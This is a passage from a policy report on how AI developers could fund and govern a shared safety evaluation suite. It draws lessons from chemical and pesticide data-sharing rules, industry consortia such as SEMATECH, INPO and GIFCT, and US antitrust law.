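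The small number of disputes may understate how many small companies were dissatisfied. ECHA's *Survey of 2013 SME registrants* (2014) received answers from 143 small and medium-sized firms that had registered for the first time. About 70% had no difficulty with the management of their data-sharing group, and most reported a good experience with access to data and cost sharing. But "62 of respondents" (it is unclear from the summary whether this is a number or a percentage) had paid for data they didn't need, and very few of them disputed it. A firm with ten employees and a registration deadline may find it cheaper to overpay than to argue. ECHA also surveyed only firms that had managed to register, so it missed any that had given up because of the price.

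A larger study, the European Commission's *Monitoring the Impacts of REACH on Innovation, Competitiveness and SMEs* (2015), found more discontent. It estimated that companies spent €459 million registering 2,998 substances in 2013, or about €153,000 per substance. A significant share of firms still considered cost sharing a problem, and letters of access were a particular burden for small and micro firms. One of its case studies concluded that some cost-sharing conditions used in 2010 were unfair and discriminatory.

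Both studies predate the 2016 rules, which the European Commission adopted partly because poor data sharing had harmed smaller firms. The studies therefore support itemised bills but can't show how well the new rules have worked. An AI consortium could easily itemise its bills too, so that a start-up could see it was paying for biology tests and not for a share of another developer's autonomy research.

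### How the US settles disputes over pesticide data

Under the American pesticide statute, the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA), companies negotiate how much one pays to use another's safety data. A company that wants to sell a pesticide must support its application to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) with safety data, and it can cite a rival's studies instead of repeating them. According to the EPA's *Pesticide Registration Manual*, the company that submits data on a new active ingredient generally has ten years of exclusive use. For other data, the submitter is entitled to compensation for 15 years after submission. A rival that cites those data must offer to pay, and if the two companies can't agree on an amount, an arbitrator makes a binding decision. Anyone can cite a government study free of charge. If companies and a government paid for a study jointly,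 compensation can be required only for the privately funded part. The same rule would suit an AI evaluation suite built partly with public money.

*Determining Compensation for Subsequent Use of Test Data Under FIFRA* (Coil, 1986) explains that the statute contains no formula for compensation. Large manufacturers argued that a newcomer should pay for the value of entering the market early. Smaller competitors wanted to pay a share of the tests' cost, divided either equally or in proportion to market share.

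The method of dividing the bill can change a company's share tenfold. In 1983, arbitrators ordered the chemical company PPG to pay its rival Stauffer $1,465,000, half the cost of the data on a corn herbicide. They added a royalty of 15 cents a pound for ten years, worth roughly $14 million, because the data had let PPG start selling about five years sooner. PPG challenged the award in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, arguing in *PPG Industries, Inc. v. Stauffer Chemical Co.* (1986) that arbitrators could award only a share of actual costs. Coil agrees with PPG, because Congress had rejected exclusive rights to older data so that competitors could enter the market, and a price equal to the whole benefit of entering keeps them out.

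Other arbitrators have divided the cost in different ways. In a 1985 dispute between FMC and Tricon, the arbitrators declined to choose between equal shares and shares based on market share, calling both "only the initial negotiating positions of two parties". But they advised that any market-share formula should use expected future sales, because past sales can mislead. AI developers would face the same problem with revenue, which can change greatly in a year.

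In 2001 a panel ordered Griffin to pay Cheminova $13.3 million, almost half the cost of 118 studies of the insecticide malathion. Griffin had argued for a lower bill because of its smaller market share, but the panel split the cost according to the opportunity to compete. The panel took about 18 months to reach that figure, with 11 days of hearings and 16 witnesses. Griffin then disputed whether a court could make it pay, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in *Cheminova A/S v. Griffin L.L.C.* (2002) that a court could. The EPA's only sanction was to cancel Griffin's registration, and by then Griffin had been selling the product for more than three years. A consortium that could only expel members would have the same weakness, since a developer could use the tests for a launch and leave before paying.

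*Sixth Circuit Limits Contractual Recovery of FIFRA "Data Compensation" Costs*, an article by the law firm Taft, reports that Drexel and Syngenta divided their data costs for the weedkiller atrazine by market share after arbitration and agreed to do the same in future.

The economist Richard Just collected awards from 1980 to 1999. The following are from Just's *The Welfare Economics of Sharing Fixed Costs of Product Safety Regulation*:

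| Case | Share of data cost claimed | Share awarded | Award as a percentage of the money claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ciba-Geigy v. Farmland, 1980 | 100% | 9.5% | 3.0% |
| Union Carbide v. Thompson-Hayward, 1982 | 50% | 33.3% | 3.9% |
| Stauffer v. PPG, 1983 | 50% | 50% | 100%, plus the royalty |
| American Cyanamid v. Aceto, 1987 | 50% | 35% | 58.3% |
| Ciba-Geigy v. Drexel (atrazine), 1994 | 25% | 5.5% | 22.0% |

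The companies also disputed the size of the bill. Union Carbide said its data had cost $689,000, but a one-third share came to $51,760, which implies an accepted cost of about $155,000. An applicant therefore commits to paying before it knows the price, which Just compares to signing a blank cheque.

A clear default might prevent much of this. The Toxic Substances Control Act, another American law, divides test costs by market share. According to a 1990 EPA statement quoted by Just, companies testing under one section of that law had always settled the division themselves. Those companies may have had less to fight over, but when the default is known in advance, nobody has much to gain by holding out for an unusually generous arbitrator.

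The formula also affects who can enter the market. Sellers of generic pesticides start with perhaps 2% to 5% of sales, and Just (2006), in *Anticompetitive Impacts of Laws that Regulate Commercial Use of Agricultural Biotechnologies*, estimates that they usually earn less than $1 million a year on a product. An equal share of a large testing bill can exceed everything they expect to earn. Just concludes that large shares can delay or prevent generic competition, which harms farmers and consumers. AI start-ups would be in a similar position if regulators or customers came to expect results from a common evaluation suite and the established developers set equal dues.

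FIFRA spares some small firms through its formulators' exemption, which covers companies that buy a registered ingredient and put it into their products. A business that builds an application on a tested AI model could have a similar exemption. That exemption should not extend automatically to companies that retrain an open-weight model, because retraining can remove the safeguards that the original tests checked.

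### Charging developers that join later

Equal shares can also reward waiting. As Just points out, the first generic company to arrive under FIFRA owes half of the test costs, the second a third and the third a quarter. For data that cost $12 million, they would pay $6 million, $4 million and $3 million. The original company would collect $13 million, more than it had spent, and the first generic company would have paid twice as much as the last. With refunds of the kind REACH requires, all four companies, including the original one, would end up paying $3 million each.

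Refunds need one change for AI, because tests lose value as models outgrow them and questions leak. Suppose three developers build a $12 million suite that will last three years, and a fourth joins for the final year. They could treat each year as a separate $4 million item, since it would be unfair to charge the newcomer a quarter of the original cost for an old suite. The founders would each pay $1.33 million a year for the first two years, and all four developers would each pay $1 million in the third, bringing each founder's total to about $3.67 million. A developer that waited would save money only for the years it went without the tests.

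## What happened when other industries pooled research and safety work?

Chemical and pesticide companies share the cost of safety data because the law requires the data. Most joint research and safety work is voluntary, so companies decide whether to join, how much to pay and how much effort to make. American chip makers, drug companies, chemical producers, nuclear operators and internet platforms have all set up voluntary joint programmes since 1979. The evidence of success is much better for some of these programmes than for others.

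### SEMATECH and the cost of chip research

Japanese chip makers gained market share so fast in the early 1980s that the US Defense Department worried about relying on foreign suppliers. In 1987, 14 American companies, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, set up the SEMATECH consortium to improve their manufacturing methods. Irwin and Klenow report in *High-tech R&D subsidies* (1996) that the Defense Department paid just under half of SEMATECH's budget of about $200 million a year.

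Each SEMATECH member paid 1% of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. These limits favoured large companies, since a company with sales of $50 million paid 2% while one with sales of $3 billion paid 0.5%. Members also lent SEMATECH more than half of its 400 technical staff. Executives at Cypress Semiconductor and other small companies said they couldn't afford the dues, or spare their best engineers for a year or more at SEMATECH's site in Texas.

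SEMATECH left its members free to do their own research, and it did not design or sell chips itself. At first it tried to keep its results from companies that hadn't paid. Equipment makers had to wait a year before selling non-members any machines developed with its help, and members had exclusive use of its other results for two years. Non-members and equipment makers objected strongly to the ban on sales, and SEMATECH later dropped both rules, though members could still get new machines six to nine months early. An AI consortium that took public money would probably face similar objections if it kept test software from non-members.

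Irwin and Klenow tested whether SEMATECH raised its members' total research spending, by committing them to research that each would otherwise have left to the others, or lowered it, by sparing them from duplicating one another's work. They compared 71 American chip companies between 1970 and 1993, allowing for lasting differences between companies and for good and bad years in the industry. Relative to non-members, members cut their research spending by 1.0 to 1.8% of sales, or about $300 million a year, which supports the explanation that SEMATECH reduced duplication.

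Dues of 1% of sales could produce a saving that large because each member's dollar brought in many others. If 14 equal members each paid $1 and the government matched it, SEMATECH had $28 to spend. Suppose each of those dollars replaced θ dollars of a member's own research. The member's net saving for each dollar of dues was then

28θ − 1

A saving of $1.40 per dollar of dues, which matches the estimate of about 1.4% of sales, requires θ to be only 0.086. Each dollar of joint research could therefore be worth less than nine cents to each member and still account for the whole saving. At the same θ, joint research without the government's money would have saved each member only 20 cents per dollar of dues. Taxpayers were spending about $100 million a year, so the net saving to the country was closer to $200 million than $300 million.

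The estimate is limited because the data covered only six of the 14 founding members and companies chose whether to join. *SEMATECH Revisited*, a later assessment, calls the effect small and only marginally significant. Irwin and Klenow's own figures suggest greater statistical significance, since their main estimates are 2.7 to 3.8 times the standard error and about two is usually enough. A bigger problem is that their productivity estimates were too imprecise to show whether members learned as much as before while spending less. For AI developers, the equivalent question would be whether a cheaper common suite of evaluations still caught as many dangers.

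Link, Teece and Finan (1996), in *Estimating the Benefits from Collaboration*, looked at returns instead of research budgets and concluded that SEMATECH's projects had paid off for its members. The study covered projects completed by April 1993 and did not try to estimate the return to society. Intel believed that better production had saved it $200 million to $300 million, in return for contributing about $17 million a year.

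Other members were less satisfied, because SEMATECH shifted its spending toward projects with equipment makers, from less than $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million of a $233 million budget in 1991. Better machines helped the whole American industry without requiring chip makers to reveal much to one another, but they gave each member less of an advantage over nonmembers. LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they were leaving, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that SEMATECH had abandoned work on more advanced chips to give cash to equipment companies.

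Members had to give two years' notice before leaving, a rule that AI developers could copy. In the earlier example, developer C could gain $4.1 million by suddenly stopping its payments while A and B kept paying. If C had to give notice, A and B could plan to stop on the same day, and C would gain nothing by leaving.

SEMATECH, a consortium started with the help of public money, announced in 1994 that it would give up its government subsidy after fiscal 1997. It later became International SEMATECH, an international collaboration of private companies. Some of the founders had left, but companies were willing to fund the consortium themselves, and their investment was still growing when the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* reviewed it.

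### Drug companies that test one another's tests

The closest match to shared AI evaluations comes from medicine. A company has to check whether a new drug damages organs such as the kidneys before giving it to large numbers of patients. The standard blood tests often detect kidney damage late. Drug companies had developed their own alternatives, but a regulator had little reason to accept a test that only its inventor had tried. *The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium*, a review of the companies' joint work, says that cooperation could overcome both the cost of proving that a test works and disputes over intellectual property.

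The Critical Path Institute (C-Path), an independent non-profit, set up the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium in 2006. According to C-Path, the consortium brought together more than 200 scientists from the 16 largest drug companies and from non-profit research groups, with advisers from the American and European regulators. Members shared their tests and checked whether they worked in other companies' laboratories. By 2011, the consortium had 18 corporate members (Clinical Leader, 2011).

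One group of members of the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium compared seven proteins in urine with the two standard blood tests for kidney damage, and submitted the results to regulators in the United States, Europe and Japan. *Critical Path Institute's Predictive Safety Testing Consortium Announces Special Issue* describes the ten papers in which the group published the results. The American and European regulators accepted the first of the urine tests for animal studies in 2008, a step known as qualification. After a regulator qualifies a test, any company can use it for the approved purpose without proving again that it works.

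Qualifying a test for use in people took another ten years. In October 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved, for use in early trials, a measure that combines six urine proteins. It was the first clinical safety test of its kind the agency had qualified, according to FNIH and C-Path's *FNIH Biomarkers Consortium and Critical Path Institute Achieve the First Ever Qualification* (2018). The consortium has since won approval for a liver test.

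Six companies (Amgen, AstraZeneca, Eli Lilly, Johnson & Johnson, Merck and Pfizer) and two non-profits paid for the human kidney project, according to C-Path's *FDA Accepts Qualification Plan for Urine Biomarker Panel*. The six companies evidently expected enough benefit to justify paying, even though every other drug company can use the result and could in theory free ride. They run many trials, and they could use the new measure only if the regulator accepted it. Other members may have contributed staff or samples instead of money, so the list of funders does not show which members were free riding.

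No study has compared members' drugs with those of non-members, so the evidence of benefit consists mainly of approved tests and examples of their use. In January, C-Path (2026) announced a paper on how the kidney measure had affected drug development. Employees of C-Path and two drug companies, Genentech and Merck, wrote the paper, so they are well informed but not independent.

OpenAI and Anthropic tried the first half of this approach in 2025, when they tested each other's models. But neither could then get a regulator to approve a test for a stated purpose, such as deciding whether a model needs stronger protection against biological misuse. If a government institute offered such approval, a developer would have a reason to let rivals check its tests, because it would not have to defend its methods again at every launch. An AI evaluation can become too easy within months, whereas a kidney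 test stays useful from one drug to the next. A ten-year approval process would therefore be too slow for AI, and a regulator would have to approve methods and let a custodian replace the questions.

### Responsible Care without penalties

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so each company had an interest in how the others behaved. The industry's American trade association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which all members were required to adopt. Its roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output.

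*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) explains why this arrangement invited free riding. A better reputation would benefit every member, including those that did nothing to earn it. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, called for continuing reductions without giving a figure. Members assessed their own progress each year, and no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

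King and Lenox tested the programme using the pollution data that American factories must report to the government. They followed 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996 and weighted emissions by toxicity. They compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and type of product. Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to belong to the programme, as were large companies and those with well-known names.

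Members' emissions improved no faster than non-members'. In the simpler comparisons they improved more slowly, but this difference was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for lasting differences between companies. That stricter method relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by almost half, so a member could truthfully report progress while doing no better than companies outside the programme.

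Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed the possibility that dirtier companies were more likely to join the programme. They predicted whether a company would join from the circumstances of its other plants, which should not directly affect pollution at the plant under study. For example, strict local rules might force a company to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining would then cost the company less, but the New Jersey rules would not reduce pollution at its plant in Louisiana. Using this and other methods, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year across the industry, so the increase offset nearly four years of that decline.

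The exact figure is uncertain. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version of the research, found no clear average effect on pollution per employee, though some methods showed a 7% to 9% increase in air pollution. But none of these studies found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

Responsible Care appears to have a much better record on accidents than on routine pollution. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. Matching members' plants with similar non-member plants gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents, but even that implies savings of $180 million a year. Companies may have worked harder to prevent accidents because an explosion costs them money and makes the news, while slightly more routine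 pollution does neither.

The programme may also have protected companies' reputations. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that the harm one company's accident did to other chemical companies grew after a major industry crisis and shrank after Responsible Care began. Members could therefore gain from the programme even if they did not reduce pollution.

In 2005, the association made outside certification compulsory. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, examined 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that this requirement had no significant effect on accidents. Certification is a weaker test if the auditor checks only that a company has the right procedures. An AI consortium could repeat the mistake by certifying that each member has a testing policy without checking which dangers the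 tests found and what the member did about them.

### Nuclear operators with a regulator behind them

American nuclear operators also feared that one company's accident would harm the rest. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 threatened both their reputation and their money. The federal Price-Anderson Act required the owners of other reactors to contribute if an accident cost more than the damaged plant's insurance would pay. Devanney's commentary on nuclear regulation, *Why is INPO far more effective than*, argues that this made the companies "effective insurers of each other". Within a year of the meltdown, they had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), though no law required it.

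Nuclear plant operators pay for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and sit on its board. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published one description of it, INPO had 27 members, including every company that ran a commercial reactor in the country. An outside council of 9 to 15 people, including scientists, educators and business executives, advises INPO but does not control it, according to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*.

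The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team that includes experienced operators from other plants to each site about every two years. The team watches people at work, compares what it sees with INPO's standards, and rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. INPO keeps the ratings from the public but shows them to the heads of all the member companies, so an executive whose plant does badly faces others whose companies could end up paying for an accident there.

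INPO has two stronger ways to put pressure on plants. The industry's mutual insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums, and Devanney says that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance. INPO can also tell the NRC about a plant that refuses to improve. King and Lenox report that it had done so twice, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

Peer pressure alone was sometimes too weak. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the NRC closed it in March 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board to change the company's management, and its private criticism had much more force now that the plant was losing money every day.

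American reactors became far more reliable after INPO began its work. They produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from several per reactor each year to fewer than one. Both trends are useful signs of safer operation, because badly run plants tend to break down often.

INPO's share of the credit is hard to establish. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, plants gained years of experience, and owners later had stronger financial reasons to keep them running. Every operator joined INPO, so researchers have no non-members to compare with members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that this problem is common when concentrated industries regulate themselves. Rees studied INPO in detail and judged it highly successful, and operators abroad thought well enough of its reviews to copy them.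 Bewas' *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process* describes how the World Association of Nuclear Operators based its programme on INPO's in 1991. The case for INPO is plausible, but it rests on expert judgment and a trend, while the evidence against Responsible Care comes from direct comparisons.

Nuclear operators also had little reason to hide good ideas from one another. Most sold electricity to customers in their own areas at prices set by state regulators, so a company did not lose sales by helping another plant run better. Frontier AI developers, however, compete for the same customers. If they reviewed one another's testing, reviewers could learn when a rival planned to release its next model or how it had solved a technical problem.

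### A database that its founders paid for

Three of the six members of the Frontier Model Forum already run a joint safety body, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT). Facebook (now Meta), Microsoft, Twitter (now X) and Google's YouTube founded it in 2017. Terrorist groups had been posting recruitment material and violent videos across many platforms, and governments were pressing the companies to remove them. Deleting a video from one platform did little good if people could still find it on others.

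GIFCT's main tool is a shared database of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of images, videos and documents. When one member identifies terrorist material, it can add the fingerprint without sending the material or any information about the user. Other members compare new uploads with the database and decide under their own rules whether to remove any that match. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) counts about 2.4 million hashes, which represent 408,000 distinct items because the database holds many versions of the same material. Members added about 123,500 hashes in 2025.

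The founders represented on GIFCT's board provided its operating budget, while many smaller companies used its services. This is close to Mancur Olson's prediction that the members with most at stake pay for everyone else. In 2025 GIFCT introduced compulsory dues to make its funding "more sustainable and equitable", but its annual report does not give the rates. Its income that year was $3.76 million from members and outside contributors. Governments sit on its advisory committee, but companies control the board, as its director told the Combating Terrorism Center.

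In return for their money, GIFCT's founders held all the permanent seats on its board. GIFCT later added two seats for members elected each year, and Discord and Twitch took them for 2026. Charging every member while leaving all control with the founders would have been hard to justify.

GIFCT names 23 platforms and companies that have connected or are connecting to the database, though several share owners. GIFCT had 39 members at the end of 2025, so many seem to use only its research, training or crisis alerts. This is reasonable for some members, because the database is designed mainly for material that users upload. Anthropic, which joined in 2025, is not among the 23. GIFCT does not say how many hashes each company has added, so outsiders cannot tell which companies contribute and which only search other members' entries.

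Members can comment on whether an entry belongs in the database, which would help everyone avoid removing legitimate news or commentary. Only about 2% of hashes have any such feedback, which does suggest that members leave shared work to one another. A member may check a match carefully before removing a post and still not record its conclusion. An AI incident database would have the same problem if companies used reports to fix their own models without telling others whether the fixes worked.

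GIFCT sets entry conditions but has little power over its members. Applicants must publicly ban terrorist activity, publish regular reports on the material they remove and commit to human rights. These conditions have had some effect, as three platforms published their first such report in 2025 with GIFCT's help. But New Public, in *The terrorism database big platforms rely on*, notes that members are not required to act on a match in the database, and worries that companies can use membership as an excuse for weak efforts.

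X left GIFCT in 2025, saying that it wanted to concentrate on its internal safety work. Some members had worried that X's seat on the board damaged the group's credibility because of Hamas material on the platform, according to a Sunday Times report cited by the Khaleej Times. Only members can use GIFCT's database, so X lost access to a tool for finding terrorist material on its large platform. Excluding a company may protect a group's reputation but also make the public less safe.

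GIFCT has not measured how much terrorist material would have spread without it. It reports its activity, such as the 14 times it activated its attack-response procedure in 2025. GIFCT does show that a shared database can be cheap. The database and the response to attacks together cost about $216,000 that year, or 7% of GIFCT's spending, excluding the time that companies' own staff spent finding and checking material.

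### How the cases compare with AI

| Programme | Members | Outside money | Penalty for poor effort | Closeness to members' products | Evidence of its effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMATECH | 14 companies, later 11 | Government paid nearly half | None beyond the required dues | Moderate at first, then less as money moved to suppliers | Members spent about $300 million a year less on research |
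| Predictive Safety Testing Consortium | 16 companies, later 18 | Non-profits helped to pay | None known, but regulators could reward good tests with approval | Low, since the tests work for many drugs | Regulators approved its tests |
| Responsible Care | About 180 companies | None significant | None in practice during the main studies | High, since it covered members' own plants | Pollution no better and perhaps worse, but fewer accidents |
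| INPO | All US nuclear operators | None significant | Higher premiums, loss of insurance or action by the NRC | High, but operators competed little | Large improvement, with no comparison group |
| GIFCT | 39 platforms and companies | Some | Loss of membership | Low | Not measured |

The number of members does not explain these results well. Responsible Care had the most members and did poorly on pollution, as the theory of free riding would suggest, but it also had no penalties. INPO had more members than SEMATECH and kept all of them, because they would have lost their insurance if they had left. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum would quickly notice if one of them failed to pay, but not if one ran a test carelessly.

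Whether members contribute money or effort matters more than size. SEMATECH could check each member's dues against its sales. Responsible Care depended on what happened inside hundreds of plants, where a company could adopt the codes on paper and save the cost of following them. A joint AI evaluation suite would need both money and effort. The developers could collect the money through an ordinary contract, but they would also have to make sure that each member tested its strongest model, tried hard to draw out its abilities and acted on bad results. Of the five programmes, only INPO sent people to inspect this kind of work and had strong outside help when a member ignored its inspectors.

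AI developers have nothing equivalent to Price-Anderson. If one developer's model caused a disaster, its rivals might suffer from new regulation or lost customers, but no law would automatically make them pay part of the damages. Developers also don't need a federal licence to operate a model, as a utility does to run a reactor. A mutual insurer of the kind Trout proposes could supply some of the pressure that shared liability and licensing put on nuclear utilities. King and Lenox suggest that informed outsiders should apply the penalties, because members may hesitate to punish a company they work with or may use the rules against a competitor.

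Outside money made SEMATECH's research much cheaper for its members, but Irwin and Klenow's results do not suggest that it led them to spend more in total. If AI developers mainly want to avoid duplicate work, they should be able to pay for a common test suite themselves. A government that wants more testing than the developers would choose should make its grant conditional on extra testing, for example by paying only for tests that none of them already runs.

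AI evaluations are also closer to the companies' products than most of the work that rivals have shared. A test of hacking ability can help show a developer what its next model should learn, whereas a kidney test can show that a drug is dangerous without helping anyone invent a better one. SEMATECH moved towards working on suppliers' equipment, and AI developers could similarly start by sharing what their evaluations rely on, such as secure test environments, scoring software and human baselines. This would be easier to agree on than a common set of tasks for testing dangerous abilities, but some members might leave if they gained too little from it, as three did at SEMATECH.

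Researchers could expose the weakness of Responsible Care only because American law made every large chemical plant report its emissions, whether or not its owner had joined. King and Lenox warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI is currently one of them, because developers choose which safety results to publish and often measure them differently. To find out whether an AI consortium was reducing danger, an independent tester would need to record the same few results for members and non-members, starting before the programme began.

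## Does competition law allow rivals to share evaluations?

To run a joint evaluation suite, rivals must meet, choose tests and pay into a common fund. Competition law limits what rivals may agree to, but American and European law probably allow most forms of joint testing. The legal risk rises when developers exchange commercial plans, agree to delay releasing models or set a standard that keeps smaller companies out of the market.

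### The American rule against restraints of trade

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains somebody, so the courts ban only unreasonable restraints. Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output are usually illegal per se, which means that a court condemns them without asking why the companies made them or whether they did harm. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", by weighing the benefits to competition against the damage.

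The rule of reason does not let a court decide that competition is itself harmful, even when the claimed harm is to safety. In 1978, the Supreme Court applied this rule to the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected that defence. Developers could defend a common evaluation suite by showing that it makes tests cheaper or better and gives customers more reliable products. They would find it much harder to defend a joint delay by arguing that competition makes AI dangerous.

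The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both enforce the law, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. State attorneys general can sue too, as can customers and competitors, who normally recover three times their losses if they win.

### Sorting arrangements by risk

Felstead thinks cross-company red teaming, incident sharing and joint work on models for testing are unlikely to raise serious concerns. The table below extends that analysis to the ways of paying for and using a common suite.

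| Arrangement | Legal risk | Reason | How to lower the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common tests paid for with fixed dues | Low | Members still set their own prices and launch dates | Leave members free to run other tests |
| Incident reports without commercial details | Low | Members learn about failures, not sales plans | Send reports only to safety staff |
| Dues based on revenue or training compute | Moderate | Members could learn one another's sales or plans | Have an outside accountant collect the figures |
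| Tests of rivals' unreleased models | Moderate | Results can reveal abilities and launch dates | Use an independent tester |
| A pass mark that customers or cloud providers require | Moderate to high | It can shut out rivals | Use objective tests, open to all, with a right of appeal |
| Exchange of release dates, prices or product roadmaps | High | It helps rivals to coordinate | Keep these subjects out of meetings |
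| Agreed delays | High | They limit output | Let each developer decide alone |
| A common safety surcharge, or a division of customers | Usually illegal per se | It fixes prices or divides the market | None |

Sharing a test becomes legally riskier when developers also agree on how they must respond to a bad result. Felstead illustrates this with a scheme by Alaga and Schuett, in which developers stop work on similar models after one model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Developers who each decide independently to stop run little risk because they have made no agreement, but a court might treat a contract to stop together as an illegal limit on output. Hiring one auditor for all of them does not remove this risk, since one company's failure would still halt another's work. Objective tests would, however, strengthen the case for judging the arrangement under the rule of reason. If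 a law requires the halt, obeying it does not violate the Sherman Act.

To protect itself legally, a consortium could have an independent tester return results to each developer and let that developer decide whether to release its model. This gives up some safety, because a member could ignore a bad result. The consortium could instead require members to act on results, as the nuclear industry's inspectors do, but such a requirement is legally safer if it comes from a regulator.

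### Standards that shut out smaller rivals

A consortium can usually withhold its tests from non-members who can compete without them. In a 1985 case about a stationery buyers' cooperative that had expelled a member, the US Supreme Court declined to presume harm to competition unless the group had market power or controlled something that rivals needed to compete. Rivals may not need a test suite that only saves money, but they could need it if hospitals, banks or government departments refused to buy a model without a score from it.

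In 1961 the Supreme Court allowed Radiant Burners, a burner manufacturer, to sue the American Gas Association, which had refused to approve its product. The company alleged that its competitors influenced the association's tests, that the tests were not objective, and that utilities would not supply gas for unapproved burners. The AI equivalent would be an agreement among Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run the largest cloud services, not to host any model that had failed the consortium's tests.

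A trustworthy standards body can also be liable for what its volunteers do. An executive at a maker of boiler safety devices, who volunteered for the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, helped write a letter for the society that cast doubt on a device made by a competitor, Hydrolevel. His company then used the letter to discourage customers from buying the device. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable, although it had gained nothing. A consortium of AI developers should therefore keep employees of one developer from ruling on a competitor's model.

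Equal dues could also shut out a start-up that needed the score to sell anything. Itemised bills and lower charges for late joiners, like those in the EU's chemical rules, would make the dues easier to defend.

### What notification protects

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) reduces but does not remove the legal risk of joint research. Congress passed it in 1984 and extended it to joint production in 1993. Under the Act, courts must judge a qualifying joint venture by the rule of reason. If its members notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing, anyone who later wins an antitrust case against them over the venture can recover only actual losses, not triple damages. A member that wins can recover its legal fees if the claim was frivolous or made in bad faith.

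The lower damages could make joint testing worthwhile. In the earlier example, five developers saved $14 million by sharing a suite, or $2.8 million each on average. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a court finds their agreement illegal and puts customers' losses at $50 million. Triple damages would be $150 million, so the expected cost would be $3 million. American law allows the winner to collect the whole sum from any one defendant, so a cautious developer might count all $3 million against its $2.8 million saving and stay out. After notification, damages would not be tripled, and the expected cost would fall to $1 million.

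The Act covers systematic study, testing and the exchange of research information, so it fits a common evaluation suite well. MLCommons, the consortium behind the AILuminate safety test, notified the agencies under the Act in 2020. But several kinds of exposure remain:

- Customers and competitors can still sue, and a court can still order the work to stop.
- The limit on damages covers only what the members described in their notification.
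- The Act does not protect exchanges of costs, sales or prices unless the joint work reasonably requires them.
- It does not protect agreements to restrict members' marketing or distribution, or to divide a market.
- The guarantee of the rule of reason applies to people who make or carry out a contract, as Felstead points out, so informal exchanges between safety teams may not qualify.

Since 2004 the Act has also covered organisations that develop standards, but not the companies that take part in them. A developer that used its vote to block a rival could still owe triple damages.

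### American guidance since 2024

Until December 2024, developers could also consult guidelines on collaboration that the two federal agencies had issued in 2000. The guidelines explained when the agencies would apply the rule of reason and described "safety zones" in which they would normally not challenge a collaboration. One zone covered groups with no more than 20% of the market. Another covered joint research if at least three independent research efforts outside the group could serve as close substitutes.

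These safety zones suited small groups better than an industry-wide consortium. Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, counted at least five frontier labs in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). If there were exactly five and their work was similar enough, two could have cooperated within the safety zone, with three remaining outside the group. Adding a third member would have taken the group out of the zone, although a larger consortium would avoid more duplicate testing.

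The agencies withdrew the guidelines without replacing them. This made their response to joint testing harder to predict, but it did not make joint testing illegal, because the guidelines had only described how the agencies would apply the law. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner of the FTC and now its chairman, voted against the withdrawal.

In September 2026 Ferguson, the FTC chair, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reported that he was giving a personal opinion. His remark followed a request by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for permission to coordinate a slower pace of development, so it offers little guidance on shared evaluations.

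Two weeks later, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and board committees to review the auditors' reports. They will also meet regularly to set safety standards, which Gan notes may raise antitrust concerns. The president's signature does not protect those meetings from antitrust law, because the Supreme Court held in 1940 that informal encouragement from officials does not excuse an illegal agreement.

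### The European rules

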